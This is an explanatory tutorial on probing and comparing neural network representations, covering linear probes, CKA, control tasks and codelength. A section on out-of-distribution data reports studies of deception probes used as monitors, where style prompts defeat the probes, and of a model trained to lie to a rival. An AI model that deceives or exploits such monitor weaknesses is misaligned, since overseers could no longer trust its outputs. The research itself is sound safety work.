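# Analysing neural network representations after training, and training objectives that act on them

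## What a representation is and what can be asked of it

A neural network computes its output in stages, and each stage produces a list of numbers. The intermediate lists are the network's internal representations. Researchers study them after training in two main ways. Probing classifiers test what information can be read from a representation, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Similarity measures compare the representations of two networks, or of two stages in one network. Other work adds terms to the training objective to shape the representations while the network is learning.

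### From a sentence to a matrix

A layer is one stage of a network's computation. It takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The multipliers in the sums are the network's weights, which are the same for every input. The layer's outputs are called activations, and they depend on the input. A loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by working out whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower it, moving each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeating this many thousands of times.

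*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a grammar test of the language model Llama 3.1 8B that uses the unfinished sentence "The athlete that the managers like". A good next word is "does", because the verb has to agree with "athlete", five words back, and not with the plural "managers" in between. If the sentence began with "The athletes", a good next word would be "do".

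A transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector for each, the token's embedding. Every layer then adds two things to the vector at each position. An attention component brings in information from other positions, and a component called an MLP transforms what is already at that position. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the vector after layer i is

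r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾,

where a is the attention output, m the MLP output and r⁽⁰⁾ the embedding. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token it knows, and "does" should outscore "do".

After layer 3, the model has computed a vector of d numbers at the position of "like", where d is the model's width. In Pythia-70m, a small public model with six layers, d is 512. This vector is the representation of the sentence at that layer and position. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes it as f_l(x), the output of layer l for input x. The vector began as the embedding of "like", which is the same whether the sentence opened with one athlete or several, so any information about which it was must have come through attention.

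Doing this for 600 sentences, half of them with a singular subject, and stacking the vectors as rows gives a matrix X with 600 rows and 512 columns, or in general n rows and d columns. Each row is the vector for one input, and each column holds the values of one activation across all the inputs.

How each row is computed can affect the results. Some researchers use the vector at the last position, while others average the vectors over the sentence. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) averaged but left out the first token and any closing punctuation mark, because in most of their models those vectors were orders of magnitude longer than the rest and inflated the results.

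### Why a single activation seldom has a readable meaning

In some networks, single columns of X come close to representing one property each. Early layers of image classifiers, for example, contain activations that respond to curves and to little else. In language models, it seems to be rare for one column to stand for a property such as "singular subject". Even in word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that stand for single words, *Redefining part-of-speech classes with distributional semantic models* (2016) found the difference between nouns, verbs and other classes spread over at least a hundred components.

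Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space. A direction is a vector v of length 1 with d entries, and the component of a representation h along it is v₁h₁ + … + v_d h_d. When one entry of v is 1 and the others are 0, this component is a single activation. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

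One explanation for the mixing is that networks represent more features, meaning separate properties of the input, than they have activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, so neither number corresponded to a single feature. This arrangement causes interference, since one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too, but that is rarely a problem for features that rarely occur together. Wide representations can hold far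 more features this way, because only d directions can be exactly perpendicular in a representation with d activations, while the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d.

It is less certain whether large language models do the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis, and cites a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which single activations had several meanings even though there were no more features than activations. Cammarata (2026) attributes much of the apparent mixing to generalisation across related patterns, a proposal that *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) takes up. On any of these accounts, looking for a property along all directions is safer than assuming that it sits in one column.

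### Why two networks store the same thing differently

Suppose one network stores a quantity s in two activations as (s, 0), and its next layer reads it with the weights (1, 0). A second network, otherwise identical, stores s as (0.6s, 0.8s) and reads it with the weights (0.6, 0.8). Its next layer also receives s, because 0.36s + 0.64s = s. No test of outputs could distinguish the two networks, even though their activations differ.

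The general form is short. If the next layer computes XW, then for any invertible matrix A

(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW,

so a change to the activations disappears once the opposite change reaches the next weights. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start from this fact, and *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) draws the consequence for rotations, which are changes that leave all distances between inputs intact: where such freedom exists, an individual activation could stand for anything.

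The argument fails where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, because rotating before the function and rotating after it give different results. This happens inside a transformer's MLPs, where single activations are more useful than one would expect from the residual stream. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP activations were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama's preference for the correct verb when every other MLP activation was set to its average value. They needed roughly a hundred times as many units when they took them from the MLP's output, which is one weight matrix later.

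Rotations of the residual stream also occur in practice. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting weights. A sparse autoencoder (a tool that rebuilds a representation from a few active directions) fitted to one copy did worse on another copy than guessing the average vector. After one rotation, estimated from a single batch of activations, it recovered between 85% and 99% of the variance. McCann concludes that the copies differ by an essentially random rotation.

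That goes a little too far, because the models do share their axes slightly. De Varda and colleagues fed 627 sentences to 12 models, paired each activation in one model with its best-correlated partner in another, and checked the pairs on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 when they applied a random rotation first. The drop appeared in all 12 comparisons, although the original axes still did far worse than the best rotation they could find. Part of McCann's evidence could not have detected this slight sharing. The distance between the fitted matrix and the identity matrix, which represents no rotation, was 32 for d = 512, as expected by chance, but a matrix that only shuffles the order of the axes would score about 31.97.

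It is still unclear why the axes are shared at all. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) repeats the common explanation that the sharing comes from Adam, the usual variant of gradient descent, which scales the step for each weight separately and so treats the given axes as special. De Varda and colleagues saw almost no sharing before training and a gradual rise during it, which fits this account. The sharing is too slight to make much practical difference. Column 17 of one network cannot be expected to match column 17 of another, and a comparison has to allow for that.

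### Four questions

Researchers put four different questions to a matrix like X, and each needs its own tool.

| Question | Tool | With the athlete sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Is a property decodable from the representation? | A probe, a small classifier trained on the rows of X | Predict singular or plural from the vector at "like" |
| Does the network use the property? | An intervention: alter the representation, run the remaining layers, compare outputs | Alter whatever carries the athlete's number and see whether "does" gives way to "do" |
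| Are two representations alike? | A similarity measure such as CKA, which compares how two representations relate the same inputs to each other | Compare layer 3 with layer 4, or with layer 3 of another copy |
| Should training change the representation? | A representation loss, and a comparison of networks trained with and without it | Penalise layer 3 when number is hard to read there, then test the model's grammar |

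Answering one of these questions does not answer another, though the literature has often conflated them. In the network above that applies the weights (1, 0) to its two activations, anything stored in the second activation can be decoded perfectly, but the next layer multiplies it by zero. Belinkov attributes the problem to training the probe separately from the network, without involving the task that the network learned. A good probe score therefore shows that the representation correlates with the property, but an intervention is needed to find out whether the property affects the output.

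Whether two representations are similar is a separate question from whether they hold the same information. In McCann's experiment, a tool fitted to one copy failed on the next, but the two differed mostly by a rotation, so the failure didn't show that they held different information. Similarity scores can also miss real differences in information. As Kornblith and colleagues note, distances between rows depend mostly on the few directions along which the inputs vary most. A distance-based score can therefore be high for two networks when only one distinguishes singular from plural, if that distinction accounts for little of the variation.

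Measurements on a finished network cannot settle whether training should change a representation, because the answer depends partly on goals. For example, a probe may show that grammatical number is hard to decode at layer 3, but not whether the model would write better sentences if it were easier to decode there.

### How the tools arrived

Training classifiers on word vectors goes back at least to *The Expressive Power of Word Embeddings* (2013), which used them to identify plurals and the sentiment of words. Belinkov dates probing proper to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues used such classifiers to find out what the vectors contained. In 2016, researchers extended the method to the inside of networks. Shi, Padhi and Knight applied it to a translation system, and Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted probes to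 successive layers of image classifiers. Similarity measures date back to work by Laakso and Cottrell (2000), though *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) counts SVCCA, which Raghu and colleagues published in 2017, among the first algorithms to handle activations that do not line up between networks. Morcos and colleagues revised that approach in 2018, and a year later Kornblith and colleagues argued for CKA, a statistic that already existed elsewhere in machine learning.

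### Measuring a network and training it

Probes, interventions and similarity measures are all methods of post-hoc analysis, the study of a network after training with its weights left unchanged, or "frozen". Researchers can run the network as often as they like and even overwrite its activations during a run, but they don't change its weights. A probe has its own weights, which are trained by gradient descent. Alain and Bengio, who compare their probes to thermometers, describe how to keep this training from affecting the network.

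A representation loss removes the barrier. The training objective becomes

L = L_output + λ L_representation,

where the second term depends on internal activations and the number λ sets its weight against the first. Gradient descent now changes the layers that produce the representation, so as to lower that term. Romero and colleagues did this in 2015, when they trained a thin, deep network to match the activations of a wider and shallower one.

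Ordinary training contains no such term. Alain and Bengio point out that the usual loss for a classifier acts directly on only the last layer, and any structure in the earlier layers is a by-product. That structure can be considerable. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 94% near the input to 31% near the output.

The same formula can be used to analyse a trained network or to train one. A probe's error is a measurement when the network's weights are frozen, but it becomes a target once it is included in the training loss L. Gradient descent then changes the weights in whatever way lowers the error, including ways nobody intended, so a low error is no longer independent evidence about the representation.

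## Training a probe and reading its accuracy

A probing experiment has seven steps. The example here uses the 600 athlete sentences again, half of which have a singular subject. It tests whether a probe can predict if the subject is singular or plural from the vector at the last word after layer 3 of Pythia-70m.

1. State the property and its possible values, here singular and plural. Probing can only find properties that someone has thought to look for and, as Belinkov notes, in practice often only those for which labelled data already exist.
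2. Collect inputs and label them. The classes should be equally common and should differ in little besides the property. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, built ten such tasks from sentences in books. One task was to predict how deeply a sentence's grammatical structure is nested. Long sentences tend to be deeper, so they chose the sentences in a way that stopped length from giving the answer away.
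3. Choose a layer and a token position. There is rarely a good reason to prefer one layer in advance, so researchers often fit a separate probe at each of several. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which is about detecting sabotage and deception, uses six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.
4. Run the network over all the inputs once and store the activations. The weights are frozen, so the vectors stay the same however often the probe passes over them. Alain and Bengio got through about 100 images a second when they ran ResNet-50 each time, and about 6,000 a second when they read stored activations from disk.
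5. Split the rows into training, validation and test sets, and keep near-duplicates together. Suppose "The athlete that the managers like" is in the training set and "The athlete that the managers admire" is in the test set. A probe could then get the second one right by picking up the word "athlete", without having found anything that singular nouns share. Putting every sentence about athletes on the same side of the split prevents this. Conneau and colleagues did the same with the target words in their tense and number tasks.
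6. Fit the probe on the training rows, and use the validation rows to choose its settings.
7. Measure its accuracy on the test rows, which have played no part so far.

### The linear probe

The most common probe is linear. It computes

p = softmax(Ah + b),

where h is a representation of width d. The matrix A has d columns and one row for each of the K classes, and b is a list of K numbers. Ah + b therefore gives one score per class, s₁ to s_K. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

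p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

With two classes and d = 512, A has 1,024 entries and b has two. Each row of A defines a direction in activation space for one class, and that class scores highly when h has a large component along that direction.

Gradient descent sets A and b so as to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the n training rows,

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | hᵢ),

where zᵢ is the correct class for row i and p(zᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives it. If the scores for singular and plural are 1 and −1, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The loss for that row is 0.13 if the subject is singular and 2.13 if it is plural, so confident mistakes are expensive. With two classes only the difference between the scores matters, and many papers use a single score s = w·h + b with the loss log(1 + exp(−ys)), where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A difference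 of 2 gives 0.13 again.

Alain and Bengio chose linear probes partly because this loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Two people who fit the same linear probe to the same data should therefore reach the same loss, but this is not guaranteed if the probe has hidden layers.

If a representation has more dimensions than there are training rows, a linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones, unless the rows are linearly dependent. This can happen with the athlete sentences, because putting 60% of them in the training set gives the probe 360 rows in 512 dimensions. The loss then has no minimum, because larger weights can always reduce it a little further. The standard remedy is L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. This keeps the weights finite, but accuracy on the training rows is still not evidence about the representation.

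### How many examples

Of the remaining 240 sentences, 120 are for testing. If a probe gets 87.8% of them right, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so its true accuracy could easily be 82% or 93%. Conneau and colleagues used 100,000 sentences per task for training and 10,000 for testing. With 10,000 test sentences, the standard error falls to 0.3 points.

Most researchers cannot label that many. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, suggest starting from the comparison of interest, for example between two layers, and running a small pilot study. If the pilot gives accuracies R₁ and R₂, each can be off by up to half the gap between them before their order might change. A bound from learning theory then relates this permitted error to the number of training examples n:

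error ≤ √(2 log(2N/δ) / n),

where N is the number of different probes that the computer could represent and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. For d = 4,096 and an error of 0.05, they arrive at about 40,000 examples.

This calculation contains a mistake. The probe has 4,097 weights, each with 2³² possible values. Zhu and colleagues multiply these two numbers to get N, but N should be the number of possible combinations of weights, which is 2³² raised to the power 4,097. With that value the formula gives more than 70 million examples, so there is no theoretical guarantee that 40,000 is enough. Their practical test does not depend on the formula. They simulated repeated experiments at the recommended sizes and applied McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. In their case studies the test detected the difference more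 than 80% of the time, which meets the usual standard for a reliable comparison. Running a pilot and then simulating the full experiment therefore still seems a sensible way to choose a sample size.

### Probes at every layer of an image classifier

ResNet-50 sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Alain and Bengio fitted a linear probe after each of its 16 blocks to predict the same classes, which measured how well flat boundaries could separate the classes at each depth. A linear probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The error fell steadily to 31% after the last block, except for one rise from 76% to 77% at a point where the network shrinks the image and adds more channels (the separate maps of activations that make up a layer).

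A linear classifier can extract more information about the photograph from deeper layers, even though those layers don't contain more of it. Each block computes its output from the previous block's output, so it can lose information about the photograph but cannot add any.

Part of the improvement may be due to how Alain and Bengio set up the probes. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel into a single number, which left 256 numbers per image in the first blocks and 2,048 in the last. A probe with more inputs has an advantage. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so the growing width cannot explain all of the improvement.

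They also used probes to find a fault in a 128-layer network built to recognise handwritten digits. The network was far too deep to train normally, but it trained successfully once they added a connection that skipped the first half. The probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped layers, a fault that was not apparent from the falling loss.

### Whether 87.8 is a good score

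Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that gives a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score means little without a comparison. The table gives invented accuracies for a test of subject number on ordinary, carefully labelled sentences.

| Classifier | Accuracy (invented) | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more common class | 50.0 | That the probe gains only from one class being more common |
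| The same probe on the same network with random weights | 70.0 | That the network's training contributed nothing |
| The same probe on averaged word vectors | 79.0 | That the words alone, in any order, account for the score |
| The probe on the trained network | 87.8 | |
| A model trained directly on the task | 96.0 | That nothing could score much above 88 on these data |

Here the trained network's representation closes about half of the 17-point gap between the word vectors and the upper bound. That is respectable, but less impressive than 87.8 against a chance level of 50.

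The random network is included because untrained layers can be surprisingly useful to a probe. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for handwritten digits before training it, and the probe error fell from 8% on the input to 2% after random layers. Random weights still pass on information about the input, and the nonlinear functions between them combine it in new ways, some of which help a linear probe.

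Word vectors are a strong baseline because a sentence often gives the same information in more than one word. Conneau and colleagues found that a probe given the average of a sentence's word vectors predicted very well whether the subject was singular or plural. In 75.9% of their test sentences, the subject's number was also the more common number in the sentence, so a probe could often succeed without identifying the subject. Choosing the sentences carefully can remove this shortcut. If every sentence contains one singular and one plural noun, as "The athlete that the managers like" does, the average includes one of each regardless of which is the subject.

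How good an accuracy is depends just as much on the highest score a classifier could reach. Conneau and colleagues took their labels from an automatic parser, checked 200 sentences per task by hand, and found that the parser's label for subject number was correct in 88.0% of the sentences checked for that task. A classifier that always got the grammar right would score about 88% against those labels, so 87.8% would be close to perfect. In another of their tasks, the classifier must identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. A simple method based on word counts reached 97.8% on that task, so 87.8% would be a poor result.

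These comparisons do not show whether the network uses the property, or how much of the task the probe learned from its own training labels. Control tasks and codelength measure the latter.

### What a low score leaves open

Low probe accuracy is not a reliable sign that a representation lacks a property. Some early probing papers treated it as one, but Barez and colleagues now list this among the inappropriate uses of probing. In the ResNet-50 result, for example, the linear probe on raw pixels failed almost completely, but the pixels must contain enough information to identify the class in most cases, because the network does so with no other input.

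For example, suppose two activations are each either 0 or 1, and the property is whether they differ. A straight line can put at most three of the four combinations on the correct side. A probe with one hidden layer can classify all four correctly, so it can decode the property, while a linear probe cannot.

The probe may also have been trained on too few examples, or on activations from the wrong layer or position. At layer 3, the subject's number might still be stored only at "athlete", with attention copying it to "like" in a later layer. A low score therefore shows only that this type of probe, with this much data, could not predict the property from this layer and position.

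### Data unlike the training data

So far the test rows have come from the same source as the training rows. A probe used as a monitor also has to work on other data, and much of the recent evidence on whether probes do so comes from probes for deception. These studies usually report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every such pair the wrong way round.

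*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. Kumar fitted linear probes to the vector at the last token of each answer. The probes classified held-out answers almost perfectly, while a classifier based on word counts scored close to 0.5, which is chance level. So the probes had picked up something that was not obvious from the text.

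Kumar then added a sentence such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate" to both instructions and applied the same probes without retraining them. Kumar tested eight styles, including childlike, formal academic and sarcastic.

| Gemma 3 model | AUROC, plain answers | AUROC, average over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

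The probe was no better than chance in the largest model. Kumar attributes this to the probes having relied on incidental features of the plain answers, which larger models overwrite because they follow style instructions more thoroughly. The 4B model does not fit a simple trend with size, since its probe held up better than the 1B model's. Kumar suggests that the 4B model, too, follows style instructions only partially.

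Training on several styles helped. Kumar added answers in four of the eight styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the fragility came entirely from narrow training data.

The figures for the 27B model don't support quite so strong a claim. The probe that collapsed read layer 27, and the one that recovered read layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. The extra styles added about 0.06, which is only a small part of the recovery. The 4B model's plain probe also improved in the second experiment, from 0.778 to 0.916 on the same styles, although Kumar mentions a change of layer only for the 27B model.

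On plain answers, every layer beyond the first 30% scored above 0.996 in all four models, so those data gave almost no basis for choosing between layers. But some of these layers may generalise far better than others. If a probe has to work on unfamiliar data, the validation set in step 3 should include some.

Changes in the kind of deception were harder still. The 27B probe trained on factual questions scored 0.460 on role-play scenarios and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, although probes trained on those datasets scored 1.000 on them. A change of topic alone seems to be a much easier test. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model using lies about geography, science or history, and each probe scored 1.000 on the other two subjects. However, each subject had only 12 facts, and *Rift* warns that the probes may have learned to recognise the template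 that the examples shared.

It is also doubtful that Kumar's probes detected deception at all. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. Kumar scored these failed lies separately, and the AUROC was 0.998 on successful lies and 0.999 on failed ones for the 4B model, and 1.000 and 0.998 for the 27B model. Kumar identified successful lies only by searching for the expected answer as a string of text, which once counted "World War II" as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII", but a few such errors could hardly explain such similar scores. The simplest reading is that the probes detected the instruction to deceive, which is still in the model's context when it finishes its answer. Kumar notes that an intention to deceive would produce the same pattern, and that separating the two would require examples of deception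 that no prompt had asked for.

A probe is hard to interpret when two properties coincide throughout its training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to report the bit truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite value, so the true bit and the expected answer are always the same with an ally and always different with a rival. If a researcher trains a probe for the true bit only on conversations with allies, the labels don't determine which of the two the probe will follow.

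Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival every time. A probe fitted on ally conversations then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival conversations. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score did not mean that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from mixing the two kinds of conversation. And because the prompt states the bit outright, the probe may only be detecting a copy of it.

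Ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the problem. In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes fitted under different system prompts. Both scored perfectly on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Only test cases in which the true bit and the expected answer differ could distinguish the two probes, much as Kumar's failed lies made it possible to distinguish the instruction to lie from the lie itself.

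## Controlling for what the probe itself learns

A probe's accuracy depends on both the representation and what the probe learns from its own labelled examples. Suppose a probe must predict each word's part of speech from a representation that stores only which word it is. A flexible probe can still do well by memorising that "table" is usually a noun and "quickly" an adverb, although the network has contributed no grammatical information. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that this problem is general, because a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the input.

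Hewitt and Liang train the same probe a second time, on labels that have nothing to do with grammar, to measure how much it could memorise from the trained network's vectors. A baseline with random weights doesn't show this.

### Building a control task

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word is labelled with one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". The control task keeps the sentences and the set of 45 tags but changes which word gets which tag.

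1. List the word types, meaning the distinct words. "The dog saw the cat" has five words but only four types, because "the" occurs twice.
2. Draw one tag at random for each type, using the frequencies of the tags in the real data. "Dog" might become a preposition and "the" a past-tense verb.
3. Give every occurrence of a word the tag drawn for its type, whatever the context.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same representations with these labels, and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.

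No rule of English predicts the new tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. It can only guess the tags of words that never occurred in training, which limits its accuracy. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control tags.

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word embeddings. The table shows four probes on the first of these layers.

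| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe has about 46,000 weights, and the probe with 1,000 hidden units has over a million. The larger probe scores 0.1 points higher on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its small gain on the real tags may come from its greater capacity. Most of that capacity is unnecessary, since 10 hidden units do almost as well as 1,000. Even the linear probe memorises enough to get 71.2% of the random tags right, which is a reason to run the control for simple probes too.

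Some ways of constraining a probe work much better than others. Hewitt and Liang found that a smaller hidden layer, fewer training sentences or a penalty on large weights could raise selectivity. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, was the most popular method at the time, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units had a selectivity of only 4.1 with it.

A selective probe can still miss real structure. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. In the control version, each word type attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0, so its selectivity was negative. But it was more accurate on the real task, and Hewitt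 and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

### When accuracy and selectivity disagree about layers

With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy on real part-of-speech tags than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is a strong clue to part of speech and is easier to read from a layer close to the word embeddings.

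The reversal comes entirely from the control task. From the first layer to the second, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 points on the random ones. This is good evidence that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, but it doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang also describe the second layer as more selective for every probe on both tasks, but in their results the bilinear probe's selectivity is 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

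Another difficulty is that the representation itself can help with the control task. If only the probe can learn random labels, as Hewitt and Liang hold, control accuracy should be about the same on any representation. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this with GPT-2. When all the model's weights were replaced with random ones, accuracy on control tags fell from 69.58 to 45.71 for a probe with hidden layers and from 48.75 to 35.76 for a linear one. Training therefore made the random labels easier to learn, presumably because it made the words easier to tell apart.

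ELMo showed the opposite effect. An untrained layer on top of its trained word embeddings gave a control accuracy of 75.7, higher than the 71.2 for the trained first layer. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, so it is most useful for comparing two probes on the same representation. When two representations differ in selectivity, researchers also have to report the control accuracies, because these may account for the difference.

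### Measuring how hard a label is to learn

Test accuracy doesn't show how many examples or weights a probe needed to reach it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) accounts for this effort by treating probing as data transmission. A sender has the representations and the labels, a receiver has only the representations, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The codelength is the number of bits this takes.

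If sender and receiver share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits for that label. This is 0.014 bits when p is 0.99, 1 bit when it is 0.5, and 6.6 bits when it is 0.01. But the receiver does not have the trained probe, and sending its weights would take more bits. The online code avoids this by having both sides train the probe as the labels arrive. Voita and Titov used the same Treebank data, with 950,028 words in the training set.

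1. The sender transmits the tags of the first 0.1% of the words without any probe. With 45 equally likely tags each one costs log₂ 45 = 5.49 bits, so these 950 tags cost about 5,200 bits.
2. Both sides train a probe on these 950 words with the same design, random seed and training procedure. They end up with identical probes.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next 950 tags.
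4. Both sides train a new probe on all 1,900 words so far, and the sender encodes the next 1,900 tags with it. The blocks go on roughly doubling until a probe trained on half the data encodes the other half.

With block ends t₁, t₂, …, t_S, where t_S is the whole dataset, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(zⱼ | hⱼ).

K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, for i from 1 to S − 1. The inner sum covers the examples j in the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. The total codelength is shorter when the probe predicts well after few examples. If the probe needs most of the data, its early mistakes lengthen the code, even if its final accuracy is high.

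Voita and Titov used a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a design with low selectivity. Layer 0 in the table is ELMo's word embedding.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Codelength, real tags (kbits) | Codelength, control tags (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1 the accuracies of 97.5 for the real tags and 91.9 for the control tags are fairly close, but the control tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. Without a probe, encoding either set of tags would take 950,028 × log₂ 45, or about 5.2 million bits. The online code is about 53 times shorter than that for the real tags and about 10 times shorter for the control tags. These ratios assume that a kilobit is 1,024 bits, as Voita and Titov's compression figures imply. The code length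 per word falls from 5.49 bits to 0.10 for a real tag and 0.56 for a random one.

The accuracies already show part of this contrast, since the control probe makes about three times as many errors. Layer 0 shows more clearly what codelength adds, because the probe there is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags still need a much longer code. Once the probe has learned a regularity such as the ending "-ly", it can use it to tag new words, but it cannot predict the random tag of a new word.

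Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs at layer 0. In eight of them, judging by accuracy would identify the wrong task as the real one, but the codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 also changed with the random seed, while their codelengths remained clearly different.

Codelength on the real tags ranks layer 1 ahead of layer 2, as accuracy does, while selectivity favours layer 2. Subtracting the codelength of the real tags from that of the control tags, by analogy with selectivity, would also favour layer 2, with a difference of 602 kbits against 419 for layer 1. The real tags are therefore easiest to learn from layer 1, and the measures disagree because random tags are harder to learn from layer 2.

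A second method, the variational code, does transmit the probe's weights, and its codelength includes the bits needed to specify them precisely enough. It gave similar results at layer 1, with 85 kbits for the real tags and 470 for the control. Training also removes units that take more bits to encode than they save. Starting from 1,000 units in each hidden layer, it kept 55 and 35 for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones. The online code is easier to add to an existing experiment, because it only requires training an ordinary probe on growing portions of the data. Codelengths grow with the size of the dataset and depend on the probe's design, so they are comparable only when both are the same.

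### The case for the strongest probe

Control tasks and codelength both reward probes that manage with little. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a researcher should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They take the purpose of probing to be an estimate of mutual information. For a tag T and a representation R this is

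I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the average uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation and can make perfect use of it. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy is never lower. The gap between the two is the probe's own error, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (cross-entropy of the probe).

A better probe gives a tighter bound. For English tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimated H(T) at 3.61 bits. Their probe on the multilingual BERT language model had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the representation contains at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would lower the bound to 3.11 bits for the same representation.

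Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the task doesn't resemble language. The best way to solve it is to memorise each word's tag in a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of how people learn words.

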